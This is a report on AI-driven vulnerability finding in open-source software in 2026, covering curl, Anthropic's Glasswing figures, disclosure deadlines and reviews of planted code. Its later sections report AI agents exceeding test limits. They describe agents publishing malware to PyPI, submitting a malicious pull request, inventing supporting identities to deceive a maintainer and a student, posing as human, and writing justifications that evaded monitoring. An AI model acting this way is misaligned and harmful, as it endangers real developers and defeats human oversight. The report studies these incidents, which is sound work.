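*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published later that month, says that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, up from less than 5% in 2025. Another 43% or so described ordinary bugs, averaged over most of the year, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, also by Stenberg. Nearly six reports in ten therefore pointed to something worth fixing. *High-Quality Chaos* gives no percentage for duplicates, but says that very detailed ones had become common. People were running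 similar tools on the same code and finding the same flaws.

Curl stopped paying for reports at about the time the models improved, so curl's record isn't enough to tell which change mattered more. But when Stenberg asked on social media whether others saw the same trend, people from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark, said they did, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain better reports to those projects. The poll was unscientific, and projects that hadn't seen the trend had little reason to answer.

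Better reports did not reduce the team's work. Twice as many reports as in 2025 would take twice as long to check even if each needed the same effort, and Stenberg said in his October slides that each takes "hours to days" and that good reports take longer. They take longer because the team has to follow a plausible chain of events through real code to the end. At one report a day, the 2026 rates come to about one vulnerability and three ordinary bugs a week, and someone then has to fix them.

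In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November the team had confirmed 81. A June release fixed 18, which Stenberg called a record, and an October release fixed 22.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at finding and exploiting flaws to release to the public. Instead, it gave access to about 50 partner organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models.

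Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 says that Anthropic and its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited the flaw to pass off a fake bank website as the real one. The project has since fixed the flaw.

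The curl team received its first Mythos report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, on 6 May. After several hours' work, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. It judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", though he thought that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

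Curl was a hard test because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer easy flaws to find. A small library that nobody has scanned is likely to contain many more, as Stenberg expects of any unscanned project.

In September an Anthropic researcher, using the company's new scanning service, found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The flaw was a memory error, and the May report had found no memory errors that amounted to vulnerabilities. Either the first scan missed the flaw or a later change introduced it, so a single clean scan is weak evidence that a library is safe.

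### How many of the reported flaws have been fixed?

Anthropic publishes two records of its open-source findings. A dashboard gives the total for each stage, from possible flaws flagged by a model to patched ones. A ledger lists the findings one by one. At first each entry shows little more than a fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that the company has not altered them.

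Coopersmith (2026) shared the first totals with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals. The May figures for candidates, outside reviews and replies come from Anthropic's dashboard as it stood that month.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
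| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. Maintainers also answered a smaller share of the reports, which may mean they were overloaded or only that many reports were new.

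Many of them were certainly new. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted about 2,300 findings in the ledger that Anthropic had reported and that were still considered valid. By 2 November there were about 5,090, so more than half had appeared in the previous two months, within the 90 days that Anthropic's policy gave maintainers. The dashboard showed 421 patches in September, roughly 18% of the reports at that point. Maintainers kept patching, but the share then fell to 12% because Anthropic sent so many new reports.

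Recent reports explain only part of the backlog. By November, the 1,596 reports from May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, 967 (61%) would still have had no known patch. Some of these were probably false alarms or duplicates that didn't need one. But some of the 629 patches must have been for later reports, which would leave even more of the May reports unpatched.

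The number of patches is uncertain. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches by scanning the projects with Claude, and it probably misses some. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

### VulnCheck's criticism

The security company VulnCheck judges the same records much more harshly. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, calls the outcome "a staggering failure". It counts 37,966 findings but only 217 listed as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. It also counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism two days later, when Anthropic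 had not replied to a request for comment.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site about AI, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but misread some of them. The 37,966 findings are suspected flaws flagged by a model, and maintainers could not have fixed most of them because they have never seen them. VulnCheck also used the ledger's count of 217 fixes, when the dashboard reported 629. Both critics have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search for flaws.

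Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed", but its rules for the ledger may explain why 217 and 629 differ. The dashboard counts a patch when Anthropic learns of it. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw in the ledger only after the disclosure window closes, which in 2026 was usually about 45 days after a patch. If Anthropic also waits until then to mark a flaw as fixed in the ledger, a flaw that maintainers patched in October would still be listed in November as only reported.

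That delay can explain at most the 208 patches added after 8 September, about half of the difference of 412. The dashboard already showed 421 patches on that date, 55 days before 2 November, so a 45-day wait would have ended for all of them, yet the ledger showed only 217 as fixed. For the other 204, Anthropic may have extended the window or failed to update the entries. Garrity noticed in September that Anthropic's separate lists of security advisories did not match the ledger either.

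VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. It found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, and projects usually publish a CVE together with a fix. The dashboard's 629 is probably closer to the number of flaws maintainers have fixed, but outsiders can't check most of the 629 because Anthropic has not yet said what they were.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead interprets the duplicates as flaws that someone else found while Anthropic was waiting to report them. This does happen. According to an earlier VulnCheck article, the security company AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

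That explanation raises a different concern, because Anthropic had already sent many of these duplicates to maintainers, who had agreed to check the findings themselves but not to sort through repeated reports. On 8 October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything at once. By 2 November the dashboard showed 3,225 unchecked reports, after Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. As many as a third of the unchecked reports may therefore have been duplicates or withdrawn findings.

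### How accurate are the findings?

Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings, or 17% of the candidates, and confirmed 94.2% of them. VulnCheck doubts that figure too, which includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The figure shows that the model usually describes real behaviour in the code, but not that a maintainer would call 94% of its findings vulnerabilities.

Severity ratings show a similar gap. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings both rated. But among the findings that Garrity could compare with maintainers' ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The two comparisons cover different findings, but the firms seem to judge severity more like Claude than like the maintainers, perhaps because maintainers know how people use the library.

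Curl's experience with Anthropic's scanning service, OSS Scanner, shows how much depends on the definition of a vulnerability. Since 8 October projects have been able to sign up for the service and check the results themselves. On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. VulnCheck reported a few days later that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 it had published so far, confirmed six and not yet decided on nine. The team's final verdict, which Stenberg published later, covers the whole batch:

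- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three described behaviour that was not a bug.
- One was completely wrong, and the change it proposed would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

Curl therefore rejected 40 of the 45 as vulnerabilities, although 41 of the 45 described something that needed fixing. This result looks worse for Anthropic than VulnCheck's figures, but curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% it confirmed is not directly comparable with the 15% to 16% from April.

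Many of the bugs involved combinations of settings that no user is known to have tried. Stenberg thought the project might reconsider taking part if later reports were equally trivial. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

### What maintainers can absorb

By May several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly so they could design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably understates the time needed, because it could include only flaws already patched by May.

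Anthropic's 5,087 reports average about 7.5 per project. A lone maintainer who handled them one at a time, taking two weeks for each, would finish the last fix after 15 weeks, two weeks past a 90-day deadline. Maintainers can work on several patches at once, and minor flaws may take less time. But they also receive reports from other people, and many projects received far more than the average.

The quality of reports may matter more than the number per project. KIberblick reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws its own search found in 15 projects, an average of eight each. It credits this fix rate to the checks it makes before reporting anything. The comparison is rough, since its reports may have been older and its projects more active.

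Companies can fix flaws much faster in their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic began selling a scanning tool, its customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says most of this difference arises because open-source fixes usually require volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

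Volunteer maintainers check the results of AI scans without pay, but a company has to pay people to do it. In an example from the firm Contrast Security, which Stenberg included in his slides, an AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

The strain was also personal. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described how closely his life was bound up with curl and wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time (quoted in Willison, 2026). Curl then accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with support contracts, and called this period its "summer of bliss".

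Within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to reviewing features and improving documentation. Stenberg thought the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had been told that organisations allowed to issue CVE numbers, as curl is, must respond to some critical reports within 72 hours, but no such emergency arose. Several other projects also took time off. The OpenJS Foundation paused from 17 September to 6 October.

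Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly newsletter that curl received only seven reports in the week of its return, the first within half an hour, and that one was a confirmed vulnerability. This was about the usual rate of one a day, not the flood the maintainers had feared. Some people who would have sent reports in July must have lost interest or decided to wait longer.

No company bought a support contract because of the break, so Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may equally have been unaware of it. He did not expect attackers to have gained much from the month, but said nobody could know yet.

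Because a break only postpones the work, curl has also asked people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that outsiders can help assess and repair them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg acknowledges that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit flaws, but says the project sees no way to avoid this.

### From a visible fix to an attack

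AI has shortened the time an attacker needs to work back from a fix to the flaw. Willison (2026) summarises an August 2026 account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps to maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy's colleagues shared a patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes someone was testing his website for the kind of flaw it fixed. Discussion would normally take a few days, with a release a week or two later.

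He took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public repositories. The timing could be a coincidence, since public websites receive automated probes all the time. A probe is also not a successful attack. But he showed with his own agents that a small hint about a bug can be enough for them to find it. When one model refused the task, he switched to another that did not. A company's restrictions on its own model therefore offer limited protection when other models will do the same task.

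A fix is often visible long before users can install it. Suppose the maintainer of the subtitle library adds a fix to the public repository on day 0 and releases it on day 7, and the streaming company installs the release on day 28. If an attacker needs 14 days to work out an attack from the fix, the company is exposed for 14 days. If an agent can do it in one day, the company is exposed for 27 days, even though neither the maintainer nor the company has become slower. Releasing the fix on day 0 would shorten the exposure by a week in either case, provided the company still took 21 days to install it.

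Curl normally publishes a release every eight weeks, so a minor fix may sit in its public code for weeks before most users receive it. The project kept September's serious flaw private until the release was ready. Users of older versions stay exposed longer when nobody copies a fix into those versions, as in the cases that Roi Nisimi looks for. An agent that can compare versions can help both maintainers and attackers find such gaps.

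A published fix can also lead people to further flaws. Stenberg describes an "army of AI-using researchers" who examine each of curl's announced fixes for omissions and for similar mistakes elsewhere. They report what they find, which improves curl but gives its maintainers more reports to handle. Attackers can do the same search without reporting what they find.

The program rclone, which copies files to and from cloud storage, received about 20 vulnerability reports in its first ten years, then more than 40 in one month, about 240 times the earlier average rate. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, said in a comment quoted by Willison that about 75% contained something worth looking at, and that the reports took a huge amount of his time even with AI tools to help.

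GitHub used to assign CVE numbers to rclone's flaws in two or three days, but by August it was taking three to four weeks. rclone therefore released a set of fixes on 31 July with several numbers missing, which it thought better than waiting (rclone, 2026). It was probably right, since withholding a finished fix leaves everyone exposed. But companies that rely on CVE records to decide what to update may have overlooked the release, while anyone could read in the release notes which parts of the program had been vulnerable.

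All this makes it riskier to delay installing updates, even though a delay would have protected users from the harmful axios releases. Companies can exempt urgent fixes from the delay, but those fixes are harder to recognise when their CVE numbers arrive weeks late.

### Shorter deadlines

Faster attacks also weaken the case for long periods of secrecy. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day deadline for flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to publish details of high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and of others after 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It generally withholds full technical details until 30 days after a patch.

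Curl's serious flaw shows how tight that is. The team received the report on 15 September, confirmed it within hours and shortened its release cycle by two weeks. The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report. Curl has far more help than a thinly maintained library. It could perhaps have moved faster under a stricter deadline, but Stenberg says the team was wary of causing new problems by rushing.

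A maintainer who is making progress can ask Anthropic for another 14 days. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline expires. Maintainers had not answered 1,452 of its reports by November, though many were recent. Curl's summer break lasted 33 days, so a serious flaw reported on its first day could reach the deadline before the project reopened. The policy allows exceptions, and Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of findings.

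Thinly maintained libraries struggle most to meet short deadlines, but long ones may also put their users at the most risk, because a slow project leaves a flaw open for anyone to find. A finder can ease this conflict by sending a tested patch with the report. Anthropic includes a candidate patch where it can. At curl, a few of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

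### How many AI-found flaws have attackers used?

Of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic with finding the flaw, VulnCheck knows of two (0.45%) that attackers have exploited so far. One was in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters. VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

The figure is evidence that not every flaw a model finds soon leads to an attack. Many, like most of those in curl, are minor or depend on rare conditions. But two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.6%. Many of these CVEs are also recent, and attacks may come to light months after they happen.

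The 442 are also the flaws that projects have made public, usually with a fix. If finding them early worked as intended, users would have updated before attackers could do much harm. A low rate would then mean that Project Glasswing succeeded, not that the flaws were harmless. VulnCheck's data can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to compare the 442 with similar flaws that people found without AI, and know how quickly users installed the fixes.

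In November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch. Most of these are missing from VulnCheck's count because they have no published CVE. If an attacker used one, investigators might not connect the attack to Anthropic's report until the ledger showed what the flaw was.

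## May to September 2026: AI agents act against open-source projects on their own

In nearly all the attacks described so far, a person chose the target, even if AI helped. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that AI agents had uploaded malware to a package registry and tried to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code, although nobody had asked them to attack real projects. Agents had probably also flooded another registry with junk.

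### Two thousand packages on RubyGems

On 11 and 12 May 2026, more than 2,000 junk packages appeared on RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language. Its operators treated this as a coordinated attack and stopped accepting new accounts for about four days. The purpose was unclear. The security company Socket found more than 150 packages containing public information copied from UK local government websites.

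In September the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx concluded that a swarm of OpenAI's agents was responsible. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) sets out their evidence. A language model had written the packages, hundreds of them had "oai" in their names, and 15 gave "oai" as their author. The packages also resembled the work of agents that had taken over a German wiki in May and used it to pool answers to a web research task. The researchers think the RubyGems agents had a similar task and were using Ruby's infrastructure to fetch and pass on public data. In doing so, the agents ran their own code on servers that build documentation for Ruby packages.

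The names are weak evidence by themselves, because anyone can put "oai" in a package's name. The link to the wiki is stronger for another 83 packages, published on 18 June by agents that had opened 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May agents had opened different files, so for the packages that caused the shutdown, the researchers rely on the names, similar methods and the kind of file involved. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI was looking into the researchers' findings. OpenAI should be able to settle the question from its own records.

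If the researchers are right, the agents were not trying to harm Ruby's users. The packages had new, meaningless names, so existing programs did not depend on them. But the people who run the registry had to respond to what looked like an attack, and newcomers could not register to publish their work.

### A malicious package from Anthropic's tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one test Claude Mythos 5, a model with restricted availability, published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python registry. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

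Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the package ran on 15 real systems and stole real login details from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. No maintainer had to approve the package, since anyone can publish a new one. Automated scanners install new packages to check them, so the 15 systems are poor evidence of how many developers would have installed an unfamiliar package.

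Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth, from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An incident can therefore go unnoticed for seven months even at a company with a full record of its agents' actions, whereas registries and maintainers see only what reaches them from outside.

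### Thirty-four hours against one project

The most serious case happened in late July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute was using a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent has to break into to retrieve a protected piece of data. In one 34.5-hour run, Mythos 5 failed to get in by the permitted routes and began searching the public internet for terms connected with the simulated network. Chance matches led it to two developers unconnected with the test and to an open-source project called myNetwork. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine in the simulated network would install updates to myNetwork, and that malicious code in the project would therefore let it in.

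The agent then sent myNetwork a pull request that fixed a bug but also contained malware. It researched the developers, invented several identities, and used them to send five file transfers. Two carried malicious code, and the other three urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. UK AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened any of the transfers. The agent also left instructions intended to make developers' AI coding tools run malicious code.

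Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, recognised the malware and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters interview with Demir, the agent then altered the code, said the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept asking the maintainer to merge the change. It also used a second account to pose as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's replies: "I don't think your warning is fair".

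Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and found that he had been right. During that check the agent could briefly run commands there, but it did not escape the environment or obtain any credentials. The maintainer also concluded that the change contained malware and closed the pull request.

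UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but its *Incident Report* judges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because it depended on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier. Demir's role supports that judgement, since he had no duty to look at the pull request and two invented people nearly persuaded him that he was mistaken. Without him, the maintainer might still have found the malware, but only despite an apparent user vouching for it. A library that few people watch may have no one like him looking at its pull requests.

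Agents in other runs did less, but some of them helped one another. They took over accounts that earlier agents had left behind and used a public repository as a message board for anyone working on the same challenge. Code from one run executed on at least 53 of the temporary machines GitHub uses for automatic dependency updates, though UK AISI found no sign that it had compromised GitHub's own systems. When GitHub suspended the account involved, the agent posed as a human to appeal.

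### A crude attack, but nobody ordered it

UK AISI's technical report, which Gooding quotes, calls this the first deception of such severity that UK AISI had seen "targeted at a real person, unprompted, in the real world". People had given the agent a hacking task, but nobody had told it to target an open-source project or deceive anyone. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post had sent no malicious code, as far as anyone knows. The agent in this case combined a useful contribution, malware, invented supporters and private messages. When a stranger exposed it, it kept going, tidied up its earlier posts and considered starting again under a new name.

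The campaign against XZ Utils took more than two years to prepare, and exposure would have ended it. An agent loses much less if it is exposed, because new accounts can replace the old ones within hours. Gooding warns that overstretched projects may struggle if agents try the same approach on many repositories at once.

The attempt was not subtle. The agent asked a maintainer to trust new accounts with no history in the project, pressed for a quick merge, and attracted a public warning. The incident is good evidence that a model can write the patch and pose as the people supporting it, two kinds of work that AI seemed likely to make easier. It is not evidence that an agent could first behave well for a year, as Jia Tan did, because this one never tried. The agent also chose the wrong target, since getting the code merged would have brought it no closer to solving its task.

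There is also no sign that criminals have used agents this way. UK AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and the public cannot get these models in the configuration it tested. But an undetected attempt would look like an ordinary pull request with some supportive comments, so the absence of known cases is not very reassuring.

This attack is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off a powerful product, though the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators wondered whether incidents like it were. A student and a maintainer with no connection to the test saw the attack as it happened, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules. UK AISI also described its own mistakes in its disclosure.

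### Ten runs out of 122

The institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models, on an older and a new version of the range. It then reviewed all 212,840 messages from those runs, using both automated scans and expert readers. It counted any action beyond the limits of the test as unsanctioned.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
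| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The misbehavior rates of 8% across models and 21% for Mythos 5 come from one hacking challenge under unusual conditions, so they don't show how often the models misbehave in general. An agent fixing bugs in a library does different work and has far fewer reasons to break into anything. Even for this challenge, Mythos 5's 43 runs are too few for a precise figure. If the runs had been independent, its nine cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 35%.

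Some agents used accounts and messages that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. When one agent went beyond the test, it made it easier for others to do the same. The agent in the worst run reached myNetwork only because some invented names happened to match real ones. With other names, it might have found no target, or a less careful one.

The 19 actions are even weaker evidence of frequency. Most belonged to one campaign against myNetwork and its developers, and the others formed a few connected chains. Creating an identity, submitting a change and emailing a maintainer can count as three actions or as steps in one attempt. The list is a useful record of what the agents did, but a longer list would not necessarily mean a more dangerous model.

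### What the test allowed

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, partly to let them download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment when they went online. The institute had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the most they could do.

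The task was also faulty. SC Media reports that agents on the harder range were given the instructions for the easier one. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, those instructions prohibited access to the machine the agent was supposed to use to enter the network. Anthropic says this made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI thinks the mistake contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it, because in some runs the agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

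The agents' behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice it until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. The institute then shut down every run within an hour. It had no monitoring designed for the test, which might have blocked the malicious pull request before the maintainer saw it.

These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use, though some of them also occur there. Gooding points out that coding agents often work from incomplete or conflicting instructions, and many have internet access. A maintainer's agent might face an impossible task if a test fails for reasons outside the project. But it would normally have its filters on, and the maintainer would not have asked it to break into a network.

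### What the agent took to be real

In August, UK AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that the people it was dealing with were real. Its written reasoning called them "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If this was a sincere mistake, better information should have stopped the agent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for the institute by recreating the attack in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

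They started from the point in the run where the agent was about to submit its malicious change, and gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some trials they let the model continue for up to 50 steps, and in others they asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

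After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials, so a maintainer could not rely on such an instruction alone. The instruction might have worked better in the original task description than in a summary.

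The mistake about "personas" therefore explains the behaviour only in part, at most. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it continue. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and all the clearly invalid ones favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a settings file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers commonly use such files. The evidence is indirect, because it comes largely from what the model wrote about its own behaviour, and the researchers had no access to details of its training.

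They also tested whether the July attack was a one-off. They wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a record of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider such as an open-source maintainer.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
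| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These percentages come from situations designed to tempt the models, so they don't predict behaviour in ordinary use either. The reasons in the last column matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it expected the attempt to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. GPT-6 Astra's result is especially hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the test was giving it made-up results.

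Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. They were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they had become safer or only better at recognising a test. Constantin reports that Anthropic also found its newer models far less likely to begin the attack in replays. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment". In August the company had stressed the need to discuss how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

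Biased reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise. Anthropic's monitoring software, which reviews a model's actions afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in the company's own incident, because the model had written a justification for what it did. A maintainer who checks an agent's work by reading its explanation could miss a problem for the same reason. It is safer to check what the agent changed and whom it contacted.

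UK AISI said in August that it planned to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. By the time the October findings came out, the institute was sharing the transcripts with METR, but METR does not appear to have published a review by early December 2026. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks into the incidents in the company's own tests. Most of what the public knows about the agent's reasoning therefore comes from the institute that set up the test and the company that built the model, which shared findings with each other as they worked.

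## 2021 to 2026: can people or AI reviewers spot planted code?

Neither the student who recognised the rogue agent's malware nor Andres Freund, who found the XZ backdoor, had been asked to check the code. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that earlier attempts to plant backdoors in well-known projects failed "only by luck and manual review". Attempts known to have failed can't show how often reviewers miss planted code, so researchers have to plant flaws themselves and count how many the reviewers catch.

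### The "hypocrite commits" study

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would spot planted bugs, without telling them. They sent what they called hypocrite commits, patches that seemed to fix one problem but introduced another. The fullest count comes from Corbet's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The researchers sent five patches from two fake accounts, and three contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because they had noticed the bug.

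Three patches are too few for meaningful statistics, as Derek Jones pointed out on his blog. Even if maintainers accepted 60% of such patches, they would reject three in a row about 6% of the time. The rejections also don't prove that review works, since maintainers turn down plenty of sound patches. The study suggests that experienced reviewers can look at a planted bug and object to something else. It can't show how often that happens, or how well review would work in a library with one maintainer and no other reviewers.

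The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper. According to Corbet (2021), in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*, its four reviewers placed it in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly raised a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, from the same university, sent the kernel developers another faulty patch. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) describes how Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, thought the patch was part of the same experiment. He told maintainers to reject patches from the university's addresses by default and prepared to reverse 190 already accepted into the kernel. Pakki said the patch came from a new code-analysis tool he had written, and two days later the kernel's Technical Advisory Board said the recent patches seemed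 to have been sent in good faith.

Kroah-Hartman could see that the code was wrong, but he misjudged why. He had good reason to be suspicious, and a clumsy honest patch can look like a hostile one. Another developer examined four of Pakki's accepted patches and said three had added security holes. If so, flawed code had passed review even though no one had tried to hide the flaws.

At least 85 kernel developers helped re-examine the university's contributions, according to a reader's comment on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). They found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel (TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*).

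Wu and Lu said that they had harmed no users, had fixed three real bugs, and had received an exemption from their university's ethics board. They admitted wasting maintainers' time. One of four researchers who had complained to the conference replied that wasting people's time without their consent was itself a harm. Another commenter compared the study to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. Unlike volunteer maintainers, however, employees have usually agreed to such tests as a condition of their job. Wu and Lu could have asked the kernel's leaders for permission without warning the individual reviewers.

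The researchers withdrew the paper. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project. The project may also have made it harder for honest strangers to get their fixes accepted. The kernel developer Guenter Roeck told Lu that he was now much less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he didn't know.

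### AI reviewers and planted flaws

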